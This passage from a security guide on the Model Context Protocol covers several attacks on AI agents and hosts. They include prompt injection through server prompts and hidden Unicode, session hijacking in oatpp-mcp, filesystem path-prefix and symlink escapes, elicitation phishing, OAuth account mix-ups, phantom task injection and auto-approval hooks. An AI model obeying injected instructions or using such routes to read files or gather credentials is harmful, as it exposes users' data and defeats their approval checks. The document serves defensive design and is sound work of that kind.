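Zhao and colleagues recommend that hosts display the full content of a server's prompts and remind users to check it before it goes to the model. This would have helped Mara, because the extra sentence was in plain English at the end of a short message. It would help less with a template several pages long, because people use slash commands to avoid writing long instructions, and few will want to read them every time. A host could show the whole text at first use and afterwards highlight only changes other than the user's own arguments. It should then send exactly the messages it displayed, since a second `prompts/get` request could return different ones.

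A preview can also omit text that the model receives. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines tool descriptions containing characters that are invisible on screen but still reach the model, so the user approves a description that looks clean. The experiments covered tools, but the same characters would work in a template. A host can remove these characters or display them as codes.

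A preview that renders the server's text as a web page may itself be open to attack, so plain text is safer. The same paper cites CVE-2025-58357, a flaw that let compromised servers inject active content into the chat page of 5ire, a desktop client. Images and audio need separate treatment because a text preview cannot show instructions inside them. A linked resource can also bring in more text after the user has approved the message.

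### Pinning a template by its hash

A hash is a short value computed from a text, and changing a single letter of the text produces a different hash. A host could record a template's hash when the user approves the template and ask for approval again if the hash changes.

Pinning a prompt by its hash is difficult in MCP because the server fills in the arguments before it returns the messages. Mara's finished prompt, and therefore its hash, changes every time she reviews a new function. The host could hash the prompt's entry in the list instead, but that entry does not contain the prompt's text. The host could also request the prompt with dummy values and compare the results, but a malicious server might recognise those values and return the old text. Pinning the finished messages is therefore useful mainly for prompts with no arguments and no changing data.

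A better design would give the host the unfilled template and let the host fill in the blanks. Gaire and colleagues describe ETDI, a proposal for tools in which the author signs each version of a tool's definition and any functional change requires new approval. The same method, applied to unfilled templates, would catch the sentence added to `code_review`, unless the sentence was already there when the user first approved the template.

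If a server is installed on the user's own machine, pinning the software package is a partial substitute, because the template is often part of the code. Zhao and colleagues warn that some installation settings defeat this by fetching the latest version at every launch. A pinned program can also download its templates from elsewhere.

Scanning a server before installation was not very reliable in these tests either. The tests used ten generated malicious servers for each of twelve kinds of attack. One scanner, mcp-scan, flagged only four of the 120, all for poisoned tool descriptions. The other, AI-Infra-Guard, uses a language model to inspect the code. It caught all ten servers whose prompt functions ran malicious code and five of the ten with deceptive prompt descriptions, but it did poorly on distorted templates.

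### Labelling messages that a server wrote

As with resources, a host can label each message with the name of the server that wrote it. A label such as "written by the code-review server" shows users that the text is not their own.

It is less clear what the model should do with the label. Zhao and colleagues want models to learn to distinguish users' instructions from servers' output. That makes sense for a resource, which the model can treat entirely as data, but a prompt is supposed to contain instructions. Ignoring all of them would make the feature useless, and the label adds nothing if the model follows them all anyway. A workable compromise might let a template direct the task the user picked, while the host requires separate approval for any tool call that follows. That would interrupt the emailing attack but would not prevent the false code review.

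### Prompt hijacking in oatpp-mcp

The attacks described so far rely on a malicious server or on hostile text passing through an honest one. In October 2025, JFrog, a software security company, disclosed a flaw that let one user of an honest server interfere with another user. JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) traces the flaw to oatpp-mcp, a library that adds MCP to the C++ web framework Oat++.

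The flaw affects servers that use the library's older web transport, HTTP with server-sent events (SSE). The client keeps one connection open to receive replies and sends its requests separately, each with a session ID. The server uses that ID to send the reply to the right connection. In oatpp-mcp, the ID was the memory address of the session's data. Computers often reuse memory addresses, so an attacker could open and close many sessions, note their IDs, and wait for the server to assign one to another user. When the attacker then sent a request with that ID, the server delivered the reply to the victim.

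The victim's client still had to accept the reply. Many clients check only that a reply's number matches a request they have made, and they number requests sequentially. JFrog's researchers therefore sent many messages with low numbers until one matched. In their demonstration, a user asked Claude to find an image-processing package. The attacker's requests made the server return the name of a different package, which Claude presented, and the genuine answer was dropped.

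The "prompt hijacking" demonstration involved a package recommendation and no MCP prompt, but JFrog describes substituting a prompt as another use of the flaw. The attacker can only trigger replies that the server can produce, though a template with a free-text argument would probably let the attacker write part of the message. A label showing which server sent the reply would not expose the substitution, because the reply does come from the trusted server.

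JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025) rates the flaw 6.8 out of 10. An attacker needs network access to the server to exploit it. The advisory lists no mitigation, but the longer article recommends random session IDs with at least 128 bits of entropy and stricter client-side checks on replies. The record at GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, includes a US government assessment that lists no exploitation. That assessment dates from twenty minutes after the record's publication, so it doesn't cover later exploitation.

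The July 2026 revision removed protocol sessions and their ID header from the current web transport, Streamable HTTP. It also replaced the separate receiving connection, so each reply now comes back on its request's own response stream, and an attacker who sends a request gets the reply himself. But oatpp-mcp uses the older SSE transport, which the maintainers deprecated in March 2025 but have not removed. A server running the vulnerable code stays vulnerable until its operator replaces the code or switches off that transport.

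Servers that need to remember something between calls now issue a "handle", an identifier that the model passes back in later calls, as *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed. The news site Forkast reports that Akamai's researchers warn of attacks across customer accounts if such identifiers are predictable. Someone who guesses another user's handle might read that user's saved work, or alter it before the user's model next reads it. Random handles make guessing impractical, but they can still leak, so the server should check on every call that the handle belongs to the account making the request.

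## Roots and the failures of directory limits in 2025

Roots carry information from the host to the server, whereas resources and prompts carry the server's text into the host. Roots therefore give an attacker no direct way to inject instructions. The main danger is that users and developers mistake the list of roots for a limit on what the server can open.

### What the client sends

Suppose Ana is working on the code in `/home/ana/project`, and her host runs a server that edits files. When the server sends a `roots/list` request, the client replies with a list of roots. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2025) requires each root to have a URI that begins with `file://` and allows an optional display name. Ana's client might send `file:///home/ana/project` with the name "My Project". The reply doesn't include any files or change any permissions.

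In the November 2025 revision, the server sent this request itself, and the client could notify the server when the list changed. Since July 2026, the server can request the list only while handling a call from the client, through a multi round-trip request. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) no longer describes a change notification, so a server that needs the current list has to request it again during a later call.

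Clients MUST expose only roots with appropriate permissions, validate the URIs to prevent path traversal, implement access controls and monitor whether the roots remain accessible. They SHOULD also ask for the user's consent before sharing roots. Servers SHOULD respect the boundaries and check every path against the list of roots. The June 2025 Model Context Protocol page already had the same rules. The client's duties are stricter, but they mostly concern the list, and the client cannot see which files the server opens.

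### Why roots look like an access limit

Up to November 2025, the Model Context Protocol specification's page on roots began by stating that they "define the boundaries of where servers can operate within the filesystem", which a developer could easily mistake for access control. The current page describes roots as "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism" and states that the protocol does not enforce them. The new wording is a correction, since the protocol had not enforced roots before either.

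Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP clients* (2024) explains that servers SHOULD respect roots, rather than MUST enforce them, because the client cannot control the code a server runs. The guide is dated to the first revision, but one of its examples names a model version from May 2025, so the explanation was probably written after the specification.

An MCP server that Ana starts on her own computer normally runs with her file permissions, so it can open any file she can, including her tax return. The operating system decides whether to open a file, and it never receives the list of roots.

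The confusion has continued since the wording changed. Adobe's *Using roots to enforce scope*, last updated in May 2026, tells readers to treat roots as "explicit security boundaries". Its advice to list only narrow folders is sensible for a server that honours the list, but a reader who takes the phrase literally might install an untrusted server and expect roots to contain it. Model Context Protocol's *Provide roots*, the documentation for the official TypeScript kit, also still calls a root a boundary, just below a notice that the feature is deprecated.

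### How the reference filesystem server sets its limit

Some servers do enforce roots. The protocol's maintainers publish a reference filesystem server with tools to list, read, write and move files, and it compares every requested path with its allowed directories. According to its documentation, *Filesystem MCP Server*, the user can name those directories on the command line when the server starts. If the client supports roots, the server then requests them and replaces the whole command-line list with them, and it does this again whenever the client reports a change. If the client doesn't support roots, the command-line list stays in force. If neither source provides any directories, the server stops with an error.

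The documentation recommends roots because they can change without a restart, but they replace the command-line directories and can therefore widen the limit. Ana might start the server with `/home/ana/project` while her host lists `/home/ana` as a root, because that is the folder open in her editor. The server would then accept paths anywhere in her home directory. Another program, rust-mcp-filesystem, avoids this by default. According to Glama's *CLI Command Options*, its users have to turn roots on themselves, and it starts without write permission. A server could also accept only roots inside the command-line directories, so that a host could narrow the user's limit but never widen it.

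### The prefix error

The two flaws that became public in July 2025 were in the reference server's path check. *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, reports that Anthropic rewrote large parts of the server to support roots and that the rewrite also fixed the first flaw. The vulnerable versions therefore took their directory limits from the command line. The flaws still matter for roots because a server that takes its limits from roots needs the same kind of check to enforce them.

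*EscapeRoute*, by Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate, describes the first flaw, CVE-2025-53110. Beber found that the server checked only whether the requested path started with the text of an allowed directory. If the allowed directory is `/home/ana/project`, then `/home/ana/project-keys` passes because it starts with the same text, even though it is a separate folder beside the allowed one.

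| Requested path | Plain prefix test | Comparison of whole components |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/project/readme.txt` | Allowed | Allowed |
| `/home/ana/project-keys/server.txt` | Allowed, wrongly | Refused |
| `/home/ana/letters.txt` | Refused | Refused |

The correct method splits both paths at the slashes and compares the components in order. The allowed directory becomes "home", "ana", "project" and the requested one becomes "home", "ana", "project-keys". The third components differ, so the server refuses the request.

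The server resolved any ".." before comparing paths, so ordinary path traversal failed. An attacker's reach depended on the names of neighbouring files and folders. Embrace The Red gives the example of `/mnt/finance/data` and `/mnt/finance/data-archived`, and such names are common because people often label a copy by adding a suffix. An attacker could list, read and write files in the folder with the suffix. A prompt injection in a document inside Ana's project might make the model request a file from `project-keys`.

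### The symbolic-link error

CVE-2025-53109 involves symbolic links, which can sit inside an allowed folder and point to a file anywhere on the disk. Suppose `/home/ana/project/notes.txt` is a link to `/home/ana/taxes.pdf`. The server had a check for this, but its error handling undid the result:

1. The server compared the link's own path with the allowed directory. The link is inside the project, so it passed.
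2. The server followed the link, found that the target was outside the project, and raised an error to refuse the request.
3. A later piece of code caught the error. The developers had written this code for new files, which have no real location to look up yet, so it checked the parent folder instead. But it caught every error, including the refusal in step 2.
4. The parent folder of the link is `/home/ana/project`, which is allowed. The server therefore approved the link's path, and opening that path opened the tax return.

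The server's documentation lists no tool that creates links, so an attacker needs another way to plant one. In Beber's demonstration, a local user with few rights planted the link, using the prefix flaw to make a folder next to the allowed one. A privileged user's copy of Claude then read the link's target, the file that controls who may run commands as an administrator. A downloaded code repository could probably also supply the link, since Git can store links.

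Beber then had the server write through a link to a macOS launch agent, a settings file that starts a program when the user logs in. Calculator opened at the next login, but an attacker could have chosen a harmful program, which would run with that user's permissions. If the server ran as administrator, an attacker could take control of the whole machine.

During the tests, Claude reported that it had used a folder outside its allowed directories and suggested that this might be a vulnerability, but only after it had opened the folder. A user who reviews each tool call has a fair chance of spotting `project-keys` in a path. With the link, the call shows `/home/ana/project/notes.txt`, which gives the user no sign of a problem.

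A correct check first resolves both the allowed directory and the requested path to their real locations, following every link. It then compares the two paths by whole components, and the server opens the resolved path, not the original one. The server should fall back to checking the parent directory only after an error meaning "no such file". Even then, it must refuse if a link already has the new file's name, because the link may point to a file outside the allowed directory that doesn't exist yet. Even with these checks, someone who can change the directory may swap in a link after the check and before the server opens the file.

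### Severity and fixed versions

OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), a public vulnerability record, scores the link flaw at 7.3 out of 10, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) gives the prefix flaw the same score. Beber rated the link flaw 8.4 in a post reproduced by Intruder, another vulnerability tracker. The higher score seems reasonable because the flaw can let an attacker reach the entire disk and run programs, although the attacker must first plant a link.

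Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged them on 1 May and released the fix on 1 July. Embrace The Red independently found the prefix error and reported it on 1 June, when Anthropic was already tracking it.

The records differ on which older version is safe. Model Context Protocol's *Path validation bypass via colliding path prefix* (2025), the maintainers' advisory, lists 0.6.3 as patched but tells users to upgrade to 0.6.4 or 2025.7.01. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) recommends only 2025.7.1 (the same release as 2025.7.01), which is the safest choice.

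The Model Context Protocol repository that holds the filesystem server carries a warning that its programs are educational examples and not ready for production. The same page has instructions for connecting them to Claude Desktop, so many people have probably used the filesystem server as a finished product.

### What the list discloses

The list of roots reveals information to a server even if the server never opens a file. If Ana's root is `file:///home/ana/clients/northwind-merger`, the path reveals her login name and probably that she uses Linux, since macOS keeps home directories under `/Users`. It also shows how she arranges her work and that one of her clients may be planning a merger. Under the 2025 revisions, a server could track her moves between projects by requesting the list after each change notice.

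A folder's name can reveal a lot. In an example from *Understanding MCP clients*, a travel agent's MCP client sends a trip-planning server a list of three roots, including `client-documents`, which contains passports.

*Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) warns that a server may use the list to attempt path traversal or to reach files outside the intended folders. A malicious server on Ana's computer gains little from the list, because it can search the disk itself. A remote server gains more, because although it cannot open her files, it can put an exact path into an injected instruction and have the model fetch the file through a legitimate filesystem server, much as the malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration used a trusted one.

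A remote server that cannot open local files seldom needs to know where they are. The host can withhold the list of roots by not declaring roots on that connection. If the server needs a label for the current project, the user can supply one that contains no path.

### Honest, faulty and malicious servers

The same list has very different effects depending on which server receives it. Suppose Ana's host sends `file:///home/ana/project` to a filesystem server on her computer.

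If the server is not malicious and checks paths correctly, it refuses every path outside the project. *Understanding MCP clients* says roots are meant to prevent accidents, not stop malicious behaviour, but with such a server they also block some attacks. If a malicious document tricks the model into requesting `project-keys`, which is outside the project, the server still refuses. The attacker can still reach everything inside the project.

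An honest server with faulty checks handles ordinary requests just as one with working checks would, so Ana sees no sign of a problem. An attacker who knows the fault can get past the limit. If Ana trusted the limit enough to keep her keys in a neighboring folder, she may be worse off than with no limit.

A malicious server can ignore the list of roots. It can read Ana's files as soon as it starts, before the host has sent any roots or the model has called a tool, so no request for approval appears. It can also respect the roots in every tool call while copying other files in the background, so tests of its tools would suggest that the limit works.

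### Consent, path checks and sandboxes

Asking Ana to approve each root controls only what a server learns about her folders, not what a malicious local server can open. A dialog with the question "Allow access to `/home/ana/project`?" is therefore misleading, because such a server can read the folder even if she refuses. An accurate question would be "Tell this server that you are working in `/home/ana/project`?" Some hosts may not ask at all, since *Understanding MCP clients* describes clients that automatically share any folder the user opens.

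With the reference filesystem server, the roots Ana approves replace the server's own limit, so her consent does affect access. Her host should warn her if a new root is broader than the limit it replaces, but the host may not have a record of that limit if she set it on the command line. It's therefore safer for the server to refuse the wider root.

Path checks are worth having in any server written in good faith, and developers can test them automatically with neighbouring names and planted links. They do not protect against a malicious author, who can leave them out.

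Only the operating system can restrain a malicious local server. File permissions can do this, for example if the server runs under a separate account that cannot open Ana's home directory. A sandbox or container can also do it by giving the server a restricted view of the computer. The reference server's documentation includes a configuration for Docker, a widely used container system. The user lists each folder or file that should appear inside the container, under `/projects`, and can mark it read-only. The rest of the disk isn't visible to the server.

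A container also makes both of the 2025 flaws much less serious. If Ana shares only `project`, then `project-keys` doesn't exist inside the container, so the prefix error exposes nothing. A link to the administrator file leads to the container's own copy rather than the one on her computer. A host that sends roots may cause a practical problem, because `/home/ana/project` is probably not a valid path inside the container, where the same folder is called `/projects/project`.

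The container's protection depends on what the user shares. One example in the documentation gives the server the whole Desktop with permission to write. A user who copies it exposes everything saved there, and a user who shares her entire home directory gets very little protection. The documentation also has a configuration that runs the server directly with `npx`, a command that downloads and starts JavaScript packages, and this adds no confinement.

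The server can still misuse the folders it receives. The Docker example leaves the network on, so a malicious server could send Ana's project to the server's author. A filesystem server that communicates with a host on the same machine normally doesn't need the internet, and Docker can run a container without it. If the folder is writable, the server could also add code to a script that Ana later runs outside the container, with her full permissions. Sharing the folder read-only prevents this, but then the server cannot edit her files.

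## Elicitation and requests for users' information, from June 2025

A sandbox can keep a server away from a user's files, but the server may still obtain information by asking the user for it. Elicitation, which the maintainers added in June 2025, is the protocol's standard way to make such requests. According to Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation*, part of the official Ruby kit's documentation, the July 2026 deprecation of roots and sampling does not apply to elicitation.

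### Forms and the three possible answers

Suppose Leah asks her assistant to book a meeting room, and the booking server needs to know how many people will attend. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025), the server sends an `elicitation/create` request with a message for the user and a schema that lists the form's fields. The client builds the form, Leah types "6", and the client returns her answer to the server.

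The schema can only describe a flat form. In the June 2025 version, each field holds text, a number, a yes-or-no value or one choice from a list. A text field can require an email address, a web address or a date. The maintainers kept forms simple to make clients easier to write, but the restriction also helps security because ordinary code can check every answer and the server cannot supply its own page layout or scripts.

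The client reports the user's response as one of three actions: "accept" if the user submitted the form, "decline" if they refused, and "cancel" if they closed it without choosing. The specification suggests that a server might ask again later if the user cancels, so someone who presses Escape to dismiss a suspicious question may see it again.

Leah's answer doesn't have to pass through the model, although the server can repeat it in the tool's result. *Form mode vs URL mode in MCP elicitation*, a guide from the web-hosting company Vercel, states that form data does enter the model's context. Users should probably assume that the model might see their answers.

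### Phishing inside a trusted application

In ordinary phishing, an attacker has to get a message to the victim and lead them to a convincing fake website. A malicious MCP server can skip both steps because its elicitation request appears inside an application the user already trusts, often halfway through a task the user started. For example, if a booking server asks the user to confirm their company password to reserve a room, the host application displays the request with its own fonts and buttons.

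The model offers little protection because the server's question can reach the user without the model reading it. Vercel similarly warns that the model cannot reliably refuse a request for an API key on the user's behalf.

An honest server's question can also contain someone else's text. *MCP Server Elicitations in Codex CLI* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's coding assistant, includes sample code that asks for confirmation before deleting a database table. The code copies the table's name from the model's tool call into the question. If a hostile document has influenced the model, the "name" could include a false reassurance, which the user would read as the server's words. The server can prevent this by accepting only the names of existing tables. The confirmation is still useful because it lets the user stop a deletion she never requested.

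The June 2025 specification says that servers MUST NOT use elicitation to request sensitive information, but doesn't define the term. The November text, Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025), limits the term to secrets and credentials that grant access or authorise transactions. Requests for names, email addresses and usernames are not automatically prohibited. A date of birth or home address also seems to fall outside the definition, though either could help an identity thief. The rule applies to servers, and a malicious one will ignore it.

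### What a client can enforce

In June 2025, the client's duties towards the user were all recommendations. The November revision made several of them mandatory. Clients MUST make clear which server is asking, offer clear ways to decline and cancel, and let users review and change their answers before sending them.

As with prompt menus, the host should show the name that the user gave the connection and keep it apart from the server's text. Otherwise the server can pose as the assistant by beginning its message with "Your assistant needs you to sign in again." If Leah sees that the request comes from the room-booking server, she has a reason to wonder why it wants her company password. The name is less useful when the request seems to fit the server, such as when a malicious banking server asks for a banking password.

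Reviewing the answer mainly protects against values that the user did not enter. Since November 2025, a server can supply a default for every type of field, and clients that support defaults SHOULD fill them in. A form might arrive with a paid plan already selected, which Leah can spot and change. Reviewing her answer will not help much if the server has persuaded her to type her password.

A client could also look for requests that seem to involve secrets, although the specification doesn't require this. Checking field labels is a weak defense, because a malicious server can label a password field "room code". Looking for such requests also causes false alarms. A sample request in Claude Code's documentation has the message "Please provide your credentials", but its only field is for a username.

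Checking what the user typed is more promising for some secrets. Many services issue API keys with a recognisable prefix, and payment card numbers include a check digit, so ordinary code can often identify both. The server can't change those formats, though it could ask the user to split a key across two fields. Passwords are harder to detect because they have no fixed format. Harmless strings sometimes resemble keys, so a warning that the user can override is more practical than a block.

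Limiting the rate of questions protects against a server that keeps asking until the user gives in. The 2025 revisions recommended a limit, but the security considerations in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) omit it. A server can now ask only while handling a client's request, so it can no longer interrupt an idle user, but it can still follow each answer with another question. A client can stop this by allowing only a few questions per tool call and giving the user a button that refuses all further questions from that server.

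The November revision also required clients to return an error if a server used a mode of elicitation that the client hadn't declared. This rule works against a malicious server because the check runs in the client. The current page no longer includes the rule, but clients can still make the check.

### Why URL mode was added

Some honest servers need a secret. For example, the booking server may need access to Leah's calendar, which another company hosts. The June 2025 revision forbade the server to ask for her calendar password but offered no standard alternative.

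Five weeks later, Barbettini and Dawson (2025) proposed URL mode, which uses a web page outside the client, in SEP-1036, *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions*. They warned that servers would otherwise invent their own methods or request API keys through ordinary forms. They listed three uses for URL mode: collecting credentials, getting access to another company's service, and taking payments, which must meet the card industry's security rules. The maintainers adopted it in November 2025.

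| | Form mode | URL mode |
|---|---|---|
| Where the user answers | In a form that the client builds | On a web page at an address that the server supplies |
| Who receives the answer | The client, then the server | Whoever runs the page |
| What the user has to judge | Whether this server should have the information | Also whether the page is genuine |
| What "accept" means | The user submitted the form | The user agreed to open the address |
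| May an honest server ask for passwords or keys? | No | Yes |

The client could in principle log in to the calendar itself and give the access token to the server. Barbettini and Dawson rejected this because the server would then be passing on a token it received from the client, which MCP's security rules forbid. Barbettini's conference slides, *URL Elicitation deep dive* (2026), separate the connection between client and server from the one between server and outside service. Each connection has its own token, and the client holds only the token for the MCP server.

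### A third-party login, step by step

With URL mode, Leah can connect her calendar as follows:

1. The model calls the booking tool. The client sends the call with its access token for the booking server, which identifies Leah.
2. The server finds that it has no access to her calendar. It records that the request belongs to Leah and sends the client an address on its own website, such as `https://mcp.example.com/connect`, with a message explaining why.
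3. The client shows Leah the full address and asks whether to open it. When she agrees, the client opens the page in her browser and reports "accept" to the server.
4. The booking server's page checks that the browser is logged in as Leah and sends it on to the calendar company's login page.
5. Leah logs in there and approves the access. The calendar company sends her browser back to the booking server with a temporary code.
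6. The booking server exchanges the code for a calendar token and stores it under Leah's identity.
7. The client repeats the original call, since July 2026 with a state token from the server attached, and the server uses the stored calendar token to check when Leah is free.

The calendar company receives Leah's password, and the booking server receives the calendar token. Neither secret passes through the client or the model, so the client can't log them and an injected instruction can't make the model repeat them.

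This protects Leah much less from a malicious booking server, which would hold the calendar token and could use every permission she had approved. Still, this kind of login is usually safer than pasting an API key into a page on the server's website, because the calendar company can limit the token to certain actions, while an API key may give access to everything in the account.

The "accept" in step 3 means only that Leah agreed to open the page. She may close it, fail to log in or refuse the permission, and the client gets no direct report of which happened, so a client that displays "calendar connected" at this point may be wrong. The server has to check its own records when the client repeats the call. A server that treats "accept" as proof of payment may deliver something nobody has paid for.

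Not every client supports URL mode. Vercel's survey from August 2026 lists both form and URL modes for VS Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cloudflare's development kit for agents. Claude Code's documentation covers both, although URL mode fails according to an open bug report. The assistant Goose and Vercel's own kit support only forms, and Gemini CLI and Claude.ai support neither mode. A developer whose users have form-only clients may be tempted to ask for an API key in a form, the practice Barbettini and Dawson wanted to end.

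### Judging a web address

Several rules for URL mode apply to the client, so they can work even against a malicious server. Under the current Model Context Protocol text, a client MUST show the full address and get the user's consent before opening it, and MUST NOT fetch the page in advance. It MUST also open the page in a way that prevents the client and the model from reading what the user types. On an iPhone, this permits Apple's SFSafariViewController browser component but rules out WKWebView.

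The user still has to decide whether the address is genuine. An address that starts with `calendar.example.com.other-site.example` looks as if it belongs to the calendar company, but whoever owns `other-site.example` controls it. The specification recommends that clients highlight the domain and warn about suspicious addresses, including those with Punycode, an encoding for domain names with non-Latin letters, some of which look almost identical to Latin ones.

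The secure version of the login makes this harder because the address in the client's dialog belongs to the booking server, not the calendar company. Leah has to check again when the calendar's login page appears in her browser. The client can't help her then because the rules prevent it from seeing the page.

A genuine domain doesn't guarantee that a link is safe either. *Weaponize the MCP*, an article on MCP logins, describes consent phishing, in which an attacker registers an application with a real service and sends the victim a link to that service's own login page. When the victim logs in and approves the application, the attacker gains access to her account. Passkeys don't help because the login is real. The article is about how applications register with login services, but a malicious server could send the same kind of link through URL mode. Leah's last chance to stop the attack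 is the approval page, if it shows the application's name and the permissions it would get. She should refuse if a room-booking server requests permission to read her email.

Clients can add stricter checks, such as refusing all addresses that don't use HTTPS, including those that would launch another program on the user's computer instead of opening a web page. Barbettini and Dawson's proposal allowed only HTTPS addresses, while the specification recommends that servers use HTTPS outside development. Clients also SHOULD NOT make web addresses in forms clickable, so that a server cannot easily use a form to avoid the consent step, although a user could still copy the address into a browser.

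### The account mix-up

An attacker can exploit a login even if the server and every address are genuine. The specification describes an attack in which Alice, a malicious user of an honest server, tricks Bob, another user of the same server, into finishing a login that she started.

In the booking example, Alice asks for a room, and the server creates a link for connecting her calendar. She sends the link to Bob instead of opening it, and tells him that he needs to reconnect his calendar. Bob recognises the calendar company, logs in and approves the access. The server receives the resulting code and, because the link came from Alice's request, stores Bob's calendar token under Alice's account. When Alice next asks about her appointments, the server reads Bob's calendar, and she doesn't need to see his password or the token.

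The rules for clients do not prevent this attack, because Alice controls her own client and Bob's client is not involved. The server MUST therefore make sure that the user who started the request is the one who completes the login.

In the specification's example, the page in step 4 does this. Bob's browser has a session cookie, a small record that shows which account is logged in. The server compares that account with the one that made the tool call. Alice made the call, so the page stops before sending Bob to the calendar company. The server must get both identities from its own login system, since users and clients can supply false ones.

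A check on the first page alone may not be enough. Alice could open the link herself, pass the check, and stop when she reaches the calendar company's login page. She could then send that page's address to Bob. When he approves access, his browser returns to the booking server with a code that belongs to Alice's request. The server has to check the browser's identity again before it stores the token.

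Barbettini and Dawson ask for a check at both the beginning and the end. The specification's example spells out only the first check, then refers to a "normal OAuth flow" (OAuth is the usual standard for this kind of login). A well-built OAuth login ties the returning code to the browser that started the login, which would expose the switch, but a developer who copies only the written steps might leave that out. One example in the original proposal sends users straight to GitHub's authorisation page, so there is no first page to run a check on, and the only possible check is when the browser returns.

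### Phantom task injection

A related attack reverses the roles. The attacker starts a task, and the honest server asks the victim its question in her own client. Belt's *MCP Phantom Task Injection* demonstrated this with web sessions, elicitation and tasks, three features of the November 2025 revision. Tasks were an experimental way to run long jobs and let the client collect the results later.

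The attack needs a server that has no login and identifies each connected client only by a session ID. The attacker obtains a user's session ID, perhaps from a proxy's logs or a malicious browser extension, and uses it to send the server one request, which starts a task that needs credentials. The server asks for them over that session's open connection, which is the user's. The user sees a form from a trusted server and fills it in. The attacker then uses the same session ID to collect the task's result, which in the demonstration contained the user's credentials.

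The flaw JFrog found in oatpp-mcp also let an attacker use another person's session, but it depended on predictable IDs. Here, even a random ID gives no protection once it has leaked. Having the client name the server doesn't help either, because the question really does come from that server.

Belt rates the attack 8.1 out of 10 on the assumption that no user has to do anything, although Leah has to answer the question. The demonstration used a client's automatic-approval option in place of a real person, so it shows that the messages reach the victim but not how many people would respond. If the tool used the credentials without returning them in its result, the attacker would not see them, though he might still be able to use the account they opened.

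According to Belt, Anthropic accepted that the demonstration worked but closed the report as "Informative", because the attack relied on a server that broke existing rules. The server requested secrets through a form, did not tie the session to a verified user, and let someone else collect the task's result. A server that followed the specification would block each step. Belt calls Anthropic's position fair. Anthropic also passed the finding to the protocol's maintainers and agreed that the specification should state the authentication requirements for elicitation and tasks more clearly.

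Anthropic's answer matches the specification, but login is optional for web servers. The November text requires servers to tie elicitation to the user's identity, and to take that identity from the login system "when possible". A server with no login has no verified identity to use. Requiring a login wherever a server offers tasks or elicitation, as Belt advises, closes this gap. The July 2026 changes also help, as they do against the oatpp-mcp flaw, because an attacker who makes an ordinary tool call now receives the server's question himself.

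### When a program answers for the user

Elicitation can protect users as well as endanger them, for example when an honest server asks before deleting files. That protection depends on a person reading the question, and the server cannot tell whether anyone did because it receives only what the client sends. The Model Context Protocol documentation for the TypeScript SDK describes the reported action as what the end user did, but a function in the client returns the answer and may never have asked the user.

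Claude Code normally shows a dialog, but users can install hooks, which are programs that run at set moments. According to Claude Code's documentation, an Elicitation hook can accept, decline or cancel a request before any dialog appears. If the hook accepts a URL request, the URL never opens, but the server still receives "accept". This is another reason for servers not to treat "accept" as proof that anything happened.

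In the documentation's narrow example, a hook answers a single server's recurring question about a project key, and leaves the request to the user if the form has any other field. But the hook does not check the message above the field, so the server could change the question from "Which project should I search?" to "Which project should I delete?" and get the same answer.

A second kind of hook runs after the user has responded and can change or block her answer. This is a convenient place to look for secrets before they leave the computer, but mistakes are easy to make:

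- A hook that always returns "accept" turns a user's refusal into consent, so it has to check her original response first.
- A hook that returns "cancel" still sends the server the values she entered. Only "decline" withholds them.
- From version 2.1.105 until 2.1.284, Claude Code ignored one documented way of blocking, a top-level "block" decision. A company relying on it to withhold answers could have been sending them the whole time.

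OpenAI's Codex also lets users decide in advance how it handles elicitation requests. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, one setting determines whether Codex shows the requests to the user or rejects them automatically. The blog post *MCP Server Elicitations in Codex CLI* reports that Codex automatically approves all of them when the user starts it with an option that has "dangerously" in its name and bypasses approvals and the sandbox. The post describes this as relevant to fully automated work in which trusted servers need to proceed without a person's approval.

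Automatic approval does the most damage to honest servers' safety checks, because a malicious server can delete files within its reach without asking first. If an honest server asks "Delete 3 files?" and gets an instant yes, it will go ahead with a deletion that an injected instruction may have caused. A server can reduce this risk by requiring the user to tick a box, unticked by default, as well as accept the form, as the blog's table-deletion code does. An automatic approval that sends no form values, or only the defaults, would then fail.

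If a model answered an elicitation request instead of the user, the server's question would become part of the model's input and could contain an injected instruction. The model's reply could also give the server details from the conversation. Claude Code doesn't allow its model-based hooks to handle elicitation, although a script could still pass the question to a model. OpenAI's sample configuration for Codex has a setting that sends eligible approval prompts to an automatic reviewer instead of the user. If elicitation counts as eligible, the server could not distinguish the reviewer's answers from a person's.

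For unattended work, a client can decline every question for which the user has not written a specific rule, though some tasks will then fail. Each rule should check the message as well as the fields. In Claude Code, when several hooks respond to the same request, one refusal overrides any number of acceptances.

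## Sampling and the attacks demonstrated in 2025

Sampling lets a server send questions to the user's model and receive its answers, whereas elicitation sends questions to the user. Blueinfy's *Model Context Protocol Sampling Attack* (2026) describes a server with this ability to prompt the model as "an active prompt author". An attacker who controls such a server can use a model that someone else pays for and, in some hosts, reach private data through it.

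### A sampling request, field by field

Suppose Nadia, a programmer, asks her assistant to summarise a file of code. The model calls a summarising tool on an outside server and passes it the code. The server has no model of its own, so it sends the client a `sampling/createMessage` request containing the code and an instruction to summarise it. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) defines these fields:

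| Field | What the server puts in it | What the client can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `messages` | The conversation for the model to continue, as text, images or audio | Let the user read and edit it |
| `systemPrompt` | General instructions for the model | Change or ignore it without telling the server |
| `includeContext` | A request to add context from this server or from all servers | Change or ignore it without telling the server |
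| `modelPreferences` | Priorities for cost, speed and intelligence, and names of preferred models | Choose a different model |
| `maxTokens` | The maximum length of the answer | Generate less, but never more |
| `temperature`, `stopSequences`, `metadata` | Technical settings for the model | Change or ignore them |
| `tools`, `toolChoice` (since November 2025) | Functions the model may ask the server to run | Accept them only if it has declared support |

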